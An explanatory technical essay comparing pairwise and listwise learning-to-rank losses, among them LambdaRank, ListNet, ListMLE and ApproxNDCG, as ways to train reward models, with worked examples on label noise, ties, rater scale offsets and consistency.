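Weighting pairs by the difference between their labels also has a precedent in search. Wang, Li and colleagues show that a loss of the same form as scaled Bradley-Terry is, up to a constant, an upper bound on average relevance position. This ranking measure sums each item's grade times its place in the list, so it is lowest when the highest-graded items come first.

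### LambdaRank and the top of the list

Swezey and colleagues note that RankNet gives an error between the last two items the same weight as one between the first two. Burges, Ragno and Le show why this can be wrong for search. Suppose a query returns 100 pages and the only two relevant ones are at ranks 1 and 100. There are 98 wrongly ordered pairs, because the relevant page at the bottom is below 98 irrelevant ones. If the relevant pages move to ranks 2 and 3, only two pairs are wrongly ordered, but the first result is now irrelevant.

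LambdaRank, their alternative, multiplies the push from each pair by the change in NDCG that would follow from swapping the two items. For an item $i$ that should rank above $j$, the push is

$$\lambda_{ij}=\sigma(s_j-s_i)\,|\Delta\text{NDCG}_{ij}|$$

$$|\Delta\text{NDCG}_{ij}|=\frac{|2^{y_i}-2^{y_j}|}{\text{maxDCG}}\left|\frac{1}{\log_2(1+k_i)}-\frac{1}{\log_2(1+k_j)}\right|$$

where $k_i$ is the item's place when the model's current scores determine the order, and maxDCG is the DCG of the correct order. Burges, Ragno and Le didn't derive this rule from a loss. They tried ten rules and kept the one that worked best on validation data from web search.

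Take five answers with grades from 4 to 0, already in the right order:

| Grade | Gain, $2^{y}-1$ | Place | Discount, $1/\log_2(1+k)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | 1 | 1.000 |
| 3 | 7 | 2 | 0.631 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.431 |
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 0.387 |

Multiplying each gain by its discount and adding up the products gives a maxDCG of 21.35. Swapping the top two answers changes NDCG by $8\times0.369/21.35$, or about 0.138. Swapping the bottom two changes it by $1\times0.044/21.35$, or about 0.002, so the top pair has 67 times the weight of the bottom pair. The four pairs that include the best answer have 87% of the total weight, compared with 40% in RankNet. The three pairs among the worst three answers have less than 2%, compared with 30% in RankNet.

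The effect on the gaps is smaller than the factor of 67 suggests, because comparisons with better answers also help to separate the bottom two. If the order is right and the scores are still nearly equal, the top gap widens about 13 times as fast as the bottom one. The weights also depend on the grading scale. With labels between 0 and 1, the gain is almost linear, and the top pair of guitar explanations has only 15 times the weight of the bottom pair.

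For years nobody knew what loss these pushes minimised, but Yue and Burges (2007), in *On Using Simultaneous Perturbation Stochastic Approximation for IR Measures*, reported evidence that LambdaRank reaches a local optimum of NDCG. Burges describes one test for this, which moves the trained parameters slightly in random directions and checks whether NDCG rises. If NDCG falls in each of 459 random directions, one can be 99% confident that at most 1% of directions would improve it.

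Wang, Li and colleagues later supplied the loss with their LambdaLoss framework. In their account, LambdaRank alternates between sorting the items by their current scores and lowering a weighted RankNet loss while the weights stay fixed. This minimises a loose upper bound on a cost that falls as NDCG rises. They derive a tighter bound in which the discount part of the weight depends on how many places apart two items are, not on where they are in the list. In the example above, the top pair keeps its weight of 0.138 and the bottom pair's weight rises from 0.002 to 0.017. On one large set of web searches, the new weights raised NDCG over the top five results from 44.1% to 44.9%. With a stronger tree-based learner, they overfitted and did worse than LambdaRank's weights, while a mixture of the two did best.

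### A policy whose early answers are poor

A search engine can neglect the order of bad pages because few users read that far, but a policy at the start of training may write almost only bad answers. If most of its samples deserve a 0 or a 1, it can improve only if the reward model scores the 1s above the 0s. In the five-answer list, LambdaRank gives this pair the least weight. A LambdaRank reward model could therefore have an excellent NDCG and still give a weak or unreliable signal early in policy training, then become more useful once the policy writes answers that deserve a 3 or a 4. RankNet spreads its training more evenly over the range of answer quality.

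How serious this is depends on the training lists, because LambdaRank's weights are relative to the best answers in each list. In a list of just two answers with grades 1 and 0, the correct order has a DCG of 1 and a swap changes NDCG by 0.369. In a list of two with grades 4 and 3, a swap changes it by only 0.152, so the poor pair gets more weight than the good pair when they are in separate lists. Developers could therefore sample some training lists from the policy's starting point, so that slightly better and slightly worse answers compete for the top place. A list in which every answer has a grade of 0 would still contribute nothing.

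A cut-off makes the problem worse. Search engineers often calculate NDCG over only the first few places, so swapping two answers below the cut-off doesn't change the score, and LambdaRank gives that pair no weight. Swezey and colleagues list this loss of signal among their reasons for developing PiRank. The tighter bound of Wang, Li and colleagues does not resolve the problem with cut-offs either, since *On Optimizing Top-K Metrics for Neural Ranking Models* describes the way their framework handles them as an unsound heuristic. There is little reason to use a cut-off for a reward model with five answers per prompt.

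## Listwise losses: ListNet, Plackett-Luce and ApproxNDCG

LambdaRank uses the whole list to weight its pairs, but each gradient term still comes from comparing two answers. In *Learning to Rank*, Cao, Qin and colleagues (2007) objected that pairwise training ignores that ranking is a prediction about a list. Their alternative, ListNet, compares all the scores for a prompt with all its labels at once.

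ListNet turns the scores into a probability for every possible order of the answers, does the same with the labels, and measures the mismatch between the two distributions. Mitra (2021), in *Neural Methods for Effective, Efficient, and Exposure-Aware Information Retrieval*, points out that this takes a lot of computation. Five answers have 120 possible orders and nine have 362,880. Developers therefore use a version that takes less computation because it uses only the probability that each answer comes first, which is its softmax share.

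### ListNet reproduces the gaps between labels

For the guitar explanations, raising $e$ to the power of each label gives 2.51, 2.03, 1.79, 1.38 and 1.15. Dividing each number by their sum, 8.86, gives the target shares in the third column of the table. The scores go through the same two steps.

| Explanation | Label | Target share | Target share at temperature 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the evidence | 0.92 | 0.283 | 0.863 |
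| Short reason | 0.71 | 0.230 | 0.106 |
| Bare assertion | 0.58 | 0.202 | 0.029 |
| Wrong relation | 0.32 | 0.155 | 0.002 |
| Nonsense | 0.14 | 0.130 | 0.0004 |

To find the scores that minimise the cross-entropy between the two sets of shares, split it into two parts:

$$L_{\text{ListNet}}=-\sum_i P_y(i)\log P_y(i)+\sum_i P_y(i)\log\frac{P_y(i)}{P_s(i)}$$

The first part is the entropy of the target shares, which the scores can't change. The second is the KL divergence between the target shares and the score shares. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two sets of shares are identical. In that case

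$$\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}=\frac{e^{y_i}}{\sum_k e^{y_k}}\quad\Rightarrow\quad s_i=y_i+c$$

where $c$ is the same for every answer to the prompt. The scores that minimise ListNet are therefore the labels plus a constant. Every gap between scores equals the gap between the labels, so the separation ratio within a prompt is 1.

This makes ListNet closer to regression on differences than to a loss that uses only the order. When scores and labels both have a narrow range, the second part of the loss is approximately

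$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[(s_i-\bar s)-(y_i-\bar y)\big]^2$$

This is half the mean squared error after subtracting each prompt's average from its scores and labels. When the five guitar explanations have equal scores, the approximation gives 0.038 and the exact value is 0.037.

The shape of the loss therefore offers no obvious protection against score compression. ListNet's gradients are less than half as large as those of MSE when scores are nearly equal, so a penalty on large scores has more effect. Adding $0.1\sum_i s_i^2$ to the loss for five answers shrinks the score gaps to about half their correct size with ListNet and to two thirds with regression. Without such a penalty, optimisers such as Adam largely cancel the difference in gradient size, because they divide each step by the typical size of recent gradients. However, ListNet doesn't need to fit differences in score level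 between prompts, which may leave more of the model's capacity for differences between answers.

The ListNet scores that Bailleux and colleagues report for these explanations match the labels in both level and spread, even though adding a constant to every score leaves the loss unchanged. An output layer that keeps scores between 0 and 1 would explain the match in level, because scores that span 0.78 have little room to shift up or down.

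### The loss floor and the temperature

The lowest ListNet loss any model can reach on the guitar explanations is the entropy of the target shares, 1.573. A model that gives all five explanations the same score has a loss of $\log 5$, or 1.609, which is only 2.3% higher. The compressed regression scores, which run from 0.51 down to 0.48, have a loss of 1.606.

A nearly flat training curve is therefore hard to interpret. The floor also differs between prompts. For example, it is 1.609 for a prompt whose five answers all have the same label. Developers can subtract the entropy of the target shares from the loss before plotting it, so that a perfect fit is always zero.

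Dividing the labels by a temperature $\tau<1$ before the softmax makes the differences larger, because each target share is then proportional to $e^{y_i/\tau}$. At $\tau=0.1$ the best explanation has a target share of 0.86, and the floor falls to 0.483, while equal scores still have a loss of 1.609. The difference between these two losses is about 30 times as large as before.

If developers divide only the labels by $\tau$, the minimiser becomes $s_i=y_i/\tau+c$, so the fitted gaps grow tenfold at $\tau=0.1$. The best explanation then scores 7.8 above the nonsense instead of 0.78, and the separation ratio is 10. If they divide both labels and scores by $\tau$, the minimiser is again the labels plus a constant, but the loss differs more between good and bad fits. A separation ratio for ListNet therefore means little unless readers know the temperature and where it was applied.

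The scale of the labels has the same effect as a temperature. With grades of 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, the target shares at $\tau=1$ are 0.64, 0.23, 0.09, 0.03 and 0.01. Rescaling the grades to run from 0 to 1 at the same $\tau$ would make the targets much flatter.

A low temperature also concentrates the loss on the best answers. Suppose a model gives two neighbouring explanations the same score and gets everything else right. At $\tau=1$, this mistake raises the loss 2.4 times as much for the best two explanations as for the worst two. At $\tau=0.1$ the ratio is nearly 500, so a model can misorder poor answers with little effect on the loss, as with LambdaRank.

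One way to choose $\tau$ is to compare two answers at a time. The target odds between them depend only on their labels, and the first beats the second with implied probability $\sigma((y_1-y_2)/\tau)$. For the best explanation against the nonsense, this is 69% at $\tau=1$ and 99.96% at $\tau=0.1$. Almost any judge would prefer the best explanation, so $\tau=1$ describes judges' choices poorly. If judges prefer an answer rated 0.2 higher 75% of the time, the log-odds are 1.1 and the matching temperature is about 0.18. With that temperature on the labels, ListNet's scores have roughly the same units as Bradley-Terry scores.

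### A second loss under the same name

Some researchers use a simpler loss that skips the softmax on the labels:

$$L_{\text{softmax}}=-\sum_{i=1}^{n}y_i\log P_s(i)$$

*RankFormer* (Buyl, Missault and Sondag, 2023) calls this the "ListNet or Softmax loss", but it has a different minimiser. At the minimum, the score shares are now proportional to the labels themselves, so $s_i=\log y_i+c$. For the guitar explanations, the score gap becomes 0.26 between the best two and 0.83 between the worst two, although the label gaps are 0.21 and 0.18. An answer with a label of 0 has no finite best score if another answer to the prompt has a positive label.

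The two losses also treat a prompt with equal labels differently. If all five labels are 0, the simpler loss is zero whatever the scores, so the model learns nothing from that prompt. ListNet gives each answer a target share of 0.2, which pushes the scores together. It does the same if all five labels are 0.9, and neither loss can teach the model that the answers labelled 0.9 are better than those labelled 0.

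Buyl and colleagues worked on product search at Amazon, where many searches lead to no clicks or purchases. They argue that these searches are still informative, because the lack of clicks or purchases may mean that the whole selection was poor. Their model has a second output, trained with its own loss, that predicts the highest label in the list. Developers who need reward model scores that are comparable across prompts could similarly combine ListNet with a loss on each prompt's best or average rating.

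### Plackett-Luce uses only the order

The Plackett-Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices. A judge picks the best answer from the full set, then the best of those that remain, and continues until one is left. At each step, the probability of picking an answer is its softmax share among the remaining answers. If $s_{(j)}$ is the score of the answer that belongs in place $j$, the probability of the correct order is

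$$P(\text{order})=\prod_{j=1}^{n-1}\frac{e^{s_{(j)}}}{\sum_{k=j}^{n}e^{s_{(k)}}}$$

ListMLE, which Xia and colleagues introduced in 2008, uses the negative logarithm of the Plackett-Luce probability of the observed ranking as its loss. With two answers, it is the Bradley-Terry loss.

ListMLE uses only the order of the labels, so the gaps between them are not targets. If the scores equal the guitar labels, the model picks the right explanation with probability 0.28 for first place, 0.32 for second, 0.41 for third and 0.54 for fourth. Multiplying these gives a probability of only 0.02 for the correct order. Scores that would minimise ListNet therefore have a high ListMLE loss, and training with ListMLE pushes them further apart. With a gap of 3 between neighbouring scores, the probability of the correct order rises to 0.82. It approaches 1 as the gaps grow, so the loss for a single unanimous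 ranking has no finite minimiser, as with Bradley-Terry.

Starting from equal scores, ListMLE pushes the scores of the five explanations, from best to worst, by 0.80, 0.55, 0.22, −0.28 and −1.28. The push on the worst explanation is the largest because it is passed over in all four choices, while the best explanation is in only one. ListMLE therefore begins by separating bad answers from very bad ones. This could suit a policy whose early answers are poor, although the final gaps depend on the network and on when training stops.

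Ties are a problem for ListMLE because, as Mitra notes, graded labels can allow more than one ideal order. The developer must therefore decide how to order tied answers. Always listing them in the same arbitrary order would teach the model a difference that the judges never reported, but shuffling them each time avoids this. ListNet needs no rule for ties, since it gives equal labels equal target shares.

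### ApproxNDCG smooths the places

ApproxNDCG, which Tao Qin and colleagues introduced in 2010, tries to optimise NDCG itself. An answer's place is 1 plus the number of answers that score higher, and this number jumps when two scores cross. ApproxNDCG replaces each jump with a logistic function:

$$\hat k_i=1+\sum_{j\ne i}\sigma\!\left(\frac{s_j-s_i}{T}\right)$$

$$L_{\text{ApproxNDCG}}=-\frac{1}{\text{maxDCG}}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{2^{y_i}-1}{\log_2(1+\hat k_i)}$$

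The parameter $T$ controls the smoothing. If the scores equal the guitar labels, the best explanation has a smoothed place of 1.14 at $T=0.1$ and 2.53 at $T=1$. If all the scores were the same, every explanation would have a smoothed place of 3, so $T=1$ blurs most of the ranking.

A small $T$ approximates the true ranks more closely but leaves less gradient to train on. When two scores are $5T$ apart, the slope of the logistic function is about 38 times smaller than when they are equal. This stops correctly ordered scores from spreading much further, but it also means that a badly misplaced answer gets almost no correction, whereas RankNet's gradient is largest for those mistakes. The size of the score gaps depends mainly on $T$ and the length of training, so comparing it with the spread of the labels is not very informative.

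The table shows how each loss begins to separate the five guitar explanations if their scores start equal and can move freely. Each row gives the share of the initial widening between the best and worst scores that comes from each of the four gaps between neighbouring explanations.

| Loss | Best two | Second and third | Third and fourth | Worst two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 27% | 17% | 33% | 23% |
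| RankNet | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| ListNet, $\tau=1$ | 35% | 18% | 30% | 17% |
| ListNet, $\tau=0.1$ on labels | 88% | 9% | 3% | 0.2% |
| ListMLE | 12% | 16% | 24% | 48% |
| ApproxNDCG | 32% | 18% | 31% | 19% |

ApproxNDCG initially behaves much like ListNet because all the smoothed ranks start out equal. It puts extra weight on the top ranks only once the scores have spread out.

### What each loss costs

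For $k$ answers, regression and ListNet need about $k$ terms. ListMLE also needs about $k$ after sorting, because a running total from the bottom of the list gives all the denominators. RankNet has $k(k-1)/2$ pairs and ApproxNDCG has $k(k-1)$ logistic terms, or 36 and 72 for nine answers. These differences hardly matter for a reward model, because running a language model on nine answers takes far more computation than evaluating 72 logistic functions.

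Memory can be a tighter limit, because the simplest way to train with a listwise loss keeps all the answers to a prompt in memory together, while regression can spread them over several batches. In *RankT5*, Zhuang, Qin and colleagues (2022) could fit at most 36 passages per query, with 32 queries in a batch, when they trained a large version of the T5 language model.

ListNet also needs numerical labels, whereas ListMLE needs only an ordering. A developer who has only rankings could assign 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 to the places, but ListNet would then learn equal gaps between adjacent places, which no judge reported.

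### Evidence from text ranking and finance

Listwise losses have a good record in search. In a tutorial on the field, Liu (2009) wrote that results on LETOR, a standard collection of ranking data, seemed to favour them over pointwise and pairwise methods. Those systems mostly learned from hand-made features. Later work by Zhuang and colleagues is closer to reward modelling, because they trained T5 to read a query and a passage and return one number.

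The main data set, MS MARCO, has about 530,000 training queries. Each training list contained one relevant passage and 35 passages sampled from the other top search results. The metric, computed on about 6,800 test queries, was mean reciprocal rank, which averages 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant passage and counts zero if none is in the top ten. The encoder-decoder version of the model scored 0.421 with pointwise cross-entropy, 0.418 with RankNet's pairwise loss and 0.428 with the softmax loss. A variant of the softmax loss reached 0.434. The softmax loss also beat the pointwise loss by about the same margin at all three model sizes tested.

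The advantage carried over when Zhuang and colleagues tested models trained on MS MARCO on 15 other data sets without further training. The average NDCG over the top ten results was 0.524 with the softmax loss and 0.502 with the pointwise loss, and the softmax model did better on 11 of the 15 data sets. One of them, ArguAna, accounts for about a third of the average gain.

This does not show that listwise training beats regression on graded ratings. The labels were only 0 or 1, the pointwise loss was a classification loss rather than MSE, and the measures depended only on order.

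List length is another obstacle to applying the result to reward models. The softmax loss beat the pointwise loss only when lists had at least 20 to 30 passages. Reward-model data often have far fewer answers per prompt, such as the four to nine in InstructGPT's rankings. Graded labels may make short lists more informative, though, since marking only one passage as relevant leaves the others unranked.

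*Building Cross-Sectional Systematic Strategies By Learning to Rank* (Poh, Lim and colleagues, 2020) applied ranking losses to choosing shares. Each month the strategy bought the 100 highest-ranked shares on the New York Stock Exchange and bet against the 100 lowest-ranked. The comparison included MSE regression, RankNet, ListNet, ListMLE and a tree-based version of LambdaRank. The paper reports that ranking methods roughly tripled the Sharpe ratio, a measure of return relative to risk, compared with traditional approaches. The strategy chooses shares by rank and ignores the gaps between scores, so losses that concentrate on order suit it.

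### Evidence from offline design optimisation

Design optimisation resembles RLHF more closely, because an optimiser searches for inputs that get high scores from a learned model. Tan, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Model-Based Optimization by Learning to Rank*, trained small neural networks on existing designs and their measured quality. The designs included robot bodies, superconducting materials and DNA sequences. An optimiser then changed designs step by step to raise the network's score. The optimiser could end up with designs that the network overrated, just as RLHF can produce responses that a reward model overrates.

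Tan and colleagues first tested whether a network's squared error on unseen, high-quality designs predicts how good the final design will be. They compared five methods, each with eight random seeds. Across five tasks, the rank correlation between low error and good final designs ranged from −0.57 to 0.24. A measure of how well the network picked out the best designs predicted final quality better on every task, but its correlations ranged only from −0.09 to 0.52.

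They then trained the same kind of network with ten losses and ranked the results on each task. The table gives the average rank for each loss, where 1 would mean the best result on every task.

| Loss | Average rank |
|---|---|
| ListNet | 2.0 |
| RankCosine | 3.2 |
| MSE | 3.9 |
| RankNet | 4.4 |
| ListMLE | 6.0 |
| Softmax with raw labels | 6.2 |
| LambdaRank | 6.8 |
| Sigmoid cross-entropy | 6.9 |
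| ApproxNDCG | 7.3 |
| Binary cross-entropy | 8.3 |

ListNet came first, but MSE beat seven of the other losses, including RankNet, ListMLE and ApproxNDCG. ListNet had a higher average than MSE on four of the five tasks, but the gap was always smaller than the reported variation between seeds. On the superconductor task, for example, ListNet scored 0.517 ± 0.029 and MSE scored 0.507 ± 0.028.

Tan and colleagues argue that a network needs only to put designs in the right order, since any score with the same order has the same maximum, but their comparison gives this limited support. The three best losses all use the sizes of the labels. ListNet fits them up to an added constant, MSE fits them exactly, and RankCosine, which compares the directions of the score and label vectors, fits them up to a positive multiplier. RankNet and ListMLE use only the order and did worse. Using the sizes of the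 gaps between labels may therefore have helped, although five tasks are too few to be sure.

Another test replaced MSE with ListNet in nine existing optimisation methods. Of the 45 results, 37 improved, six stayed the same and two got worse, with a median gain of 1.7%. But the test also standardised the outputs of the ListNet models, so the gains may not come from the loss alone.

This standardisation subtracts the mean of the model's scores on the training designs and divides by their standard deviation. Tan and colleagues introduced it because ranking losses can produce scores on very different scales, which changes the size of the optimiser's steps. In a separate test, it improved the average rank of ListNet, RankCosine and MSE, though most of the differences were again within the variation between seeds. Developers who compare reward-model losses under PPO could standardise the scores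 the same way, so that they don't mistake a difference in scale for a difference in what the models have learned.

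## Clean and noisy annotations: what each loss learns

The designs in Tan and colleagues' experiments had measured qualities, but a reward model learns from judges who make mistakes. The effect of this noise depends more on the kind of error, and on how sharply a loss favours the higher label, than on whether the loss is pairwise or listwise. There is little mathematical support for Bailleux and colleagues' conclusion that listwise losses suit well-separated quality levels and pairwise losses suit noisy annotations.

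### Random errors

Suppose all careful judges prefer answer A to answer B, but a share $e$ of the recorded comparisons name the wrong winner. These errors affect the Bradley-Terry loss just as disagreement does, so the best score gap is the log-odds in the records:

$$d=\log\frac{1-e}{e}$$

This is 2.2 with 10% errors and 0.85 with 30%, so noise compresses pairwise scores too.

If careful judges are split and a share $p$ of them prefer A, then A wins a share $e+(1-2e)p$ of the recorded comparisons. With 30% errors, a gap of 1.1 ($p=0.75$) shrinks to 0.41 and a gap of 2.9 ($p=0.95$) shrinks to 0.75. Wide gaps lose proportionally more, so no single multiplier can restore both. A developer who knows the error rate can build it into the loss instead:

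$$L=-\log\big[e+(1-2e)\,\sigma(s_w-s_l)\big]$$

The best gap is then $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ again, as with clean labels.

Errors in ratings have a similar effect. Suppose the correct scores are 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B, but raters swap the two labels in a fraction $e$ of cases. The table shows the score gap that minimises each loss.

| Loss | No errors | 10% swapped | 30% swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
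| ListNet, $\tau=1$ | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.31 |
| ListNet, $\tau=0.1$ on labels | 8.0 | 2.2 | 0.85 |
| Bradley-Terry | no limit | 2.2 | 0.85 |

All four losses keep A ahead as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong. When 30% are wrong, regression and ListNet at $\tau=1$ shrink the gap by about 60%, and ListNet at $\tau=0.1$ shrinks it by about 90%. With errors in the labels, ListNet at $\tau=0.1$ behaves almost exactly like Bradley-Terry, so the temperature matters more here than whether the loss is pairwise or listwise.

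A high temperature already allows for some labelling error. Zhu and Klabjan criticise ListNet because, for ratings of 2 and 1, scores of 20 and 1 have a loss of 5.1, while scores of 1 and 2, which are in the wrong order, have a loss of only 1.0. The correct order has the higher loss because the target share of the better answer is only 0.73, as if 27% of judges preferred the other one. This softer target is a defect when labels are clean, but it protects against far too wide score gaps when they are noisy.

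These calculations assume that errors are equally common on easy and hard pairs. In their experiments, Sun and colleagues instead assume that a judge picks the better answer with probability $\sigma(\beta\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the true difference in quality and $\beta$ is the judge's ability. The best Bradley-Terry gap is then $\beta\Delta$. Less able judges shrink every gap by the same factor, and multiplying the scores by a constant reverses this. Errors from careless clicking therefore need a different correction from errors on difficult choices, even if the overall error rate is the same.

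### Split opinions

Noise can also change which answer scores higher under a given loss. Suppose every rater gives A a 0.6, while 60% of raters give B a 0.8 and the rest give it a 0.1. B's average is 0.52, so regression scores A higher by 0.08. But Bradley-Terry, trained on the choices these ratings imply, scores B higher by 0.41 because most raters prefer it.

ListNet can do either. Its best scores reproduce the average of the target shares:

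$$s_i=\log \mathbb{E}\big[P_y(i)\big]+c$$

At $\tau=1$, this puts A ahead by 0.08, like regression. At $\tau=0.1$, it puts B ahead by 0.12, because the softmax turns each rater's labels into something close to a vote for a winner.

The majority is right about B if the ratings of 0.1 are mistakes, but the average is a better guide if 40% of raters noticed a serious fault that the others missed. A developer can't tell which is true from the labels alone and would have to read some of the answers.

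### Raters with different scales

Suppose a strict rater subtracts 0.2 from every rating and a lenient one adds 0.2. If the strict rater judges an answer that deserves 0.7 and the lenient rater one that deserves 0.6, the labels are 0.5 and 0.8. A reward model trained by regression on these labels learns to score the worse answer higher.

If one rater judges both answers, the offset $b$ cancels from the difference:

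$$(y_1+b)-(y_2+b)=y_1-y_2$$

It cancels from ListNet's target shares too, because every term contains the same factor $e^b$:

$$\frac{e^{y_i+b}}{\sum_k e^{y_k+b}}=\frac{e^{y_i}}{\sum_k e^{y_k}}$$

Regression gains the same protection against offsets as pairwise losses if developers subtract each prompt's average from the labels and scores. The simpler softmax loss, which uses raw labels as weights, lacks this protection because adding a constant to the labels changes their proportions.

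The offset cancels only if the same rater scores every answer in a set. If two raters split the five answers to a prompt, the offset returns in a list that mixes their ratings. Developers can then use only pairs scored by the same rater, or treat each rater's answers as a separate, shorter list.

Some raters also use a wider or narrower range of the scale than others. A rater who uses half the range halves the score gaps that regression and ListNet (with $\tau=1$) fit. Bradley-Terry and ListMLE are unaffected because they use only the order of the scores.

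No loss removes a bias that varies between answers. A bias that affects both answers equally cancels out in a comparison, but a preference for long answers does not. If most judges share that preference, the reward model will learn it no matter how many labels it is trained on.

### Ties

Suppose 70% of judges prefer A, 10% prefer B and 20% call it a tie. Dropping the ties leaves a 7-to-1 preference for A, which gives a Bradley-Terry gap of 1.9. Counting each tie as half a win for each answer gives A 80% of the wins and reduces the gap to 1.4. Dropping ties therefore exaggerates the difference between answers that many judges find equally good.

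Rao and Kupper (1967) gave ties their own probability. Their model adds a parameter $\lambda\ge 1$:

$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\frac{e^{s_A}}{e^{s_A}+\lambda e^{s_B}}$$

The probability of a tie is one minus the probabilities of the two possible wins. For the same votes, the gap is 1.5. In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) consider the extra parameter unnecessary because a reward model has to capture preferences and need not predict how often judges will declare a tie.

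For longer lists, Zhu and Klabjan propose a loss that never compares tied answers with each other. With ratings of 3, 3, 2 and 1, each of the two best answers only has to outrank the two lower ones. This avoids ordering tied answers arbitrarily, as ListMLE requires.

### Mistakes at the top of a list

If an annotator swaps the grades of the best two answers in the list with grades from 4 to 0, LambdaRank pushes their scores in the wrong direction 67 times as strongly as it would after a swap of the worst two, for equal score gaps. With unlimited labels for an isolated pair, the weight would multiply correct and incorrect labels equally, so the best score gap would still be $\log\frac{1-e}{e}$. In a small sample, however, a network may fit a few heavily weighted mistakes and get many correct labels lower in the list wrong.

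ListNet has the same weakness at a low temperature. At $\tau=0.1$, the best guitar explanation has a target share of 0.86. If an annotator swaps its label with the label of the nonsense, the nonsense gets that share instead.

In the Plackett-Luce model behind ListMLE, the first choice compares the answer labelled best with every other answer, so if that label is wrong, all the other scores are wrongly pushed down. When scores start equal, the upward gradient on the chosen answer's score at the first choice is 0.8 with five answers and 0.97 with 36, but only 0.5 at the last choice, which is between two answers. Zhu and Klabjan object to this unevenness in long lists.

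RankNet is no safer than ListMLE when the labels wrongly rank a bad answer first, though. With five answers whose neighbouring scores are 3 apart, moving the worst answer to first place in the label ranking raises the ListMLE loss by 12 and the RankNet loss by 30, because RankNet counts all four reversed comparisons. Moving the best answer to last place raises both losses by about 30.

An experiment in search also counts against using pairwise losses for noisy labels. *An Alternative Cross Entropy Loss for Learning-to-Rank* (2019) compares LambdaMART, a tree-based version of LambdaRank, with a listwise cross-entropy loss. One series of tests padded the training lists with documents marked as non-relevant. LambdaMART's performance fell more steeply on both data sets as the noise increased, and it also degraded faster in a second series. The paper had predicted this because LambdaMART's models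 were more complex and so more likely to overfit. The result may therefore reflect model complexity as much as the loss.

### Whether the best scores give the best order

A loss is consistent if minimising it with unlimited data and a flexible model gives the best possible order. *On the Consistency of Ranking Algorithms* (Duchi, Mackey and Jordan, 2010) defines the best order as the one that contradicts the fewest recorded preferences, weighted by their strength. It proves that a broad class of convex pairwise losses, which includes Bradley-Terry, can fail to find this order. Adding margins that grow with the strength of the preference doesn't help.

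One set of proportions from their proofs makes a good example. Out of 100 comparisons between three answers:

- A beats B 25 times and never loses to it.
- B beats C once and never loses to it.
- A beats C 50 times and loses to it 24 times.

The order A, B, C contradicts 24 comparisons, one fewer than A, C, B. But minimising the Bradley-Terry loss gives the order A, C, B, with A scoring 3.3 above B and C scoring 2.5 above B. C ranks above B because it won about a third of its comparisons with A, while B never beat A.

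The data even meet the researchers' low-noise condition, because the net preference for A over C (26) is at least as large as the sum of the net preferences for A over B (25) and B over C (1).

This objection to Bradley-Terry is weaker than it may seem. The wrong order contradicts one comparison in 100, and with only one direct comparison between B and C, it is reasonable to infer their strengths from their results against A. The failure also occurs only when no set of Bradley-Terry strengths can reproduce the preferences. If judges choose as the model assumes, the true strengths minimise the loss.

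The logistic loss also has theoretical guarantees in some simpler cases, such as when items have only two levels of relevance. For that case, *Ranking with Abstention* (2023) credits Gao and Zhou (2015) with bounds for the logistic and exponential pairwise losses, and Uematsu and Lee (2017) with a proof that the pairwise hinge loss is inconsistent.

Duchi and colleagues suggest a loss that is linear in the score differences, with a penalty to keep the scores finite. The scores that minimise it depend on each answer's wins minus its defeats, which are 51 for A, −24 for B and −27 for C, so minimising it gives the right order here. The researchers prove that this holds more generally under an extra condition on these totals.

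In *The Asymptotics of Ranking Algorithms* (2013), the same three researchers recommend combining many judgements about a query before training on them. They show that complete ratings, or preferences combined in this way, make consistent losses possible. Their approach is hard to apply to typical reward-model data because each answer appears in only one comparison.

Regression can be enough to find the best order if it has the right target. In *Subset Ranking Using Regression*, Cossock and Zhang (2006) prove bounds that connect certain regression errors with errors in DCG, focusing on the top of the list. Expected DCG is highest when answers are sorted by expected gain, so regression should predict $2^y-1$ instead of the rating $y$. For example, an answer rated 4 by half the raters and 0 by the rest has an average rating of 2 and an expected gain of 7.5. An answer always rated 3 has a higher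 average rating but a gain of only 7, so regression on ratings would rank it first even though the opposite order has the higher expected DCG. For NDCG, Duchi and colleagues show that one must divide each gain by the list's highest possible DCG before averaging.

Maximising average reward does not favour divisive answers in this way. If the aim is high average ratings, regression on the ratings has the right target, even with a slightly lower NDCG.

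### Experiments that vary label quality

Sun and colleagues compared Bradley-Terry with a simpler method that trains a classifier to predict whether an answer won or lost its comparison, without showing it the other answer. The classifier's log-odds serve as the reward. They used an existing reward model as the annotator and varied $\beta$ to produce error rates from 5% to 38%. They trained on 40,000 comparisons of answers from six versions of the Gemma and Llama language models. They used each trained reward model to pick the best of 500 answers, and scored that answer with the annotator model.

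Bradley-Terry did better than the classifier when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong, but the classifier's performance fell less as errors became more common. This may be because the classifier ignores the strength of the other response in each pair. It loses useful information when labels are clean, but it also avoids fitting every noisy comparison as a precise difference.

The pointwise method handled noisy labels better, which is evidence against preferring pairwise losses for such labels. The result doesn't measure score compression, because picking the best of 500 answers depends only on how the scores rank them.

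The same experiments suggest that well-separated quality levels also help pairwise losses. For each prompt, Sun and colleagues scored ten answers and trained on either the middle two or the best and worst. Comparing the middle two answers to the same prompt often failed to produce a useful reward model. Comparing answers to different prompts helped greatly when training on the middle answers, but much less when training on the best and worst.

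The researchers also calculate that, if answer quality followed a normal distribution, doubling either the judges' ability or the spread of quality would raise the share of correct labels from 67.5% to 77.8%. Very easy pairs reliably establish which answer is better but are little help in estimating the size of the gap. The researchers' bound on the error in a score gap contains the factor $1/(p(1-p))$, which is 4 when judges are evenly split and 101 when 99% agree.

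Liu and colleagues varied how much detail each label contained. They assume that a judge's label, on a scale from 0 to 1, equals, on average, the share of people who prefer the first answer. The Bradley-Terry cross-entropy is linear in the label, so its expected value depends only on that average. Binary, three-level and five-level labels therefore lead to the same best scores with unlimited data. Finer labels are less noisy, and the researchers prove that this tightens a standard bound on overfitting when data is limited.

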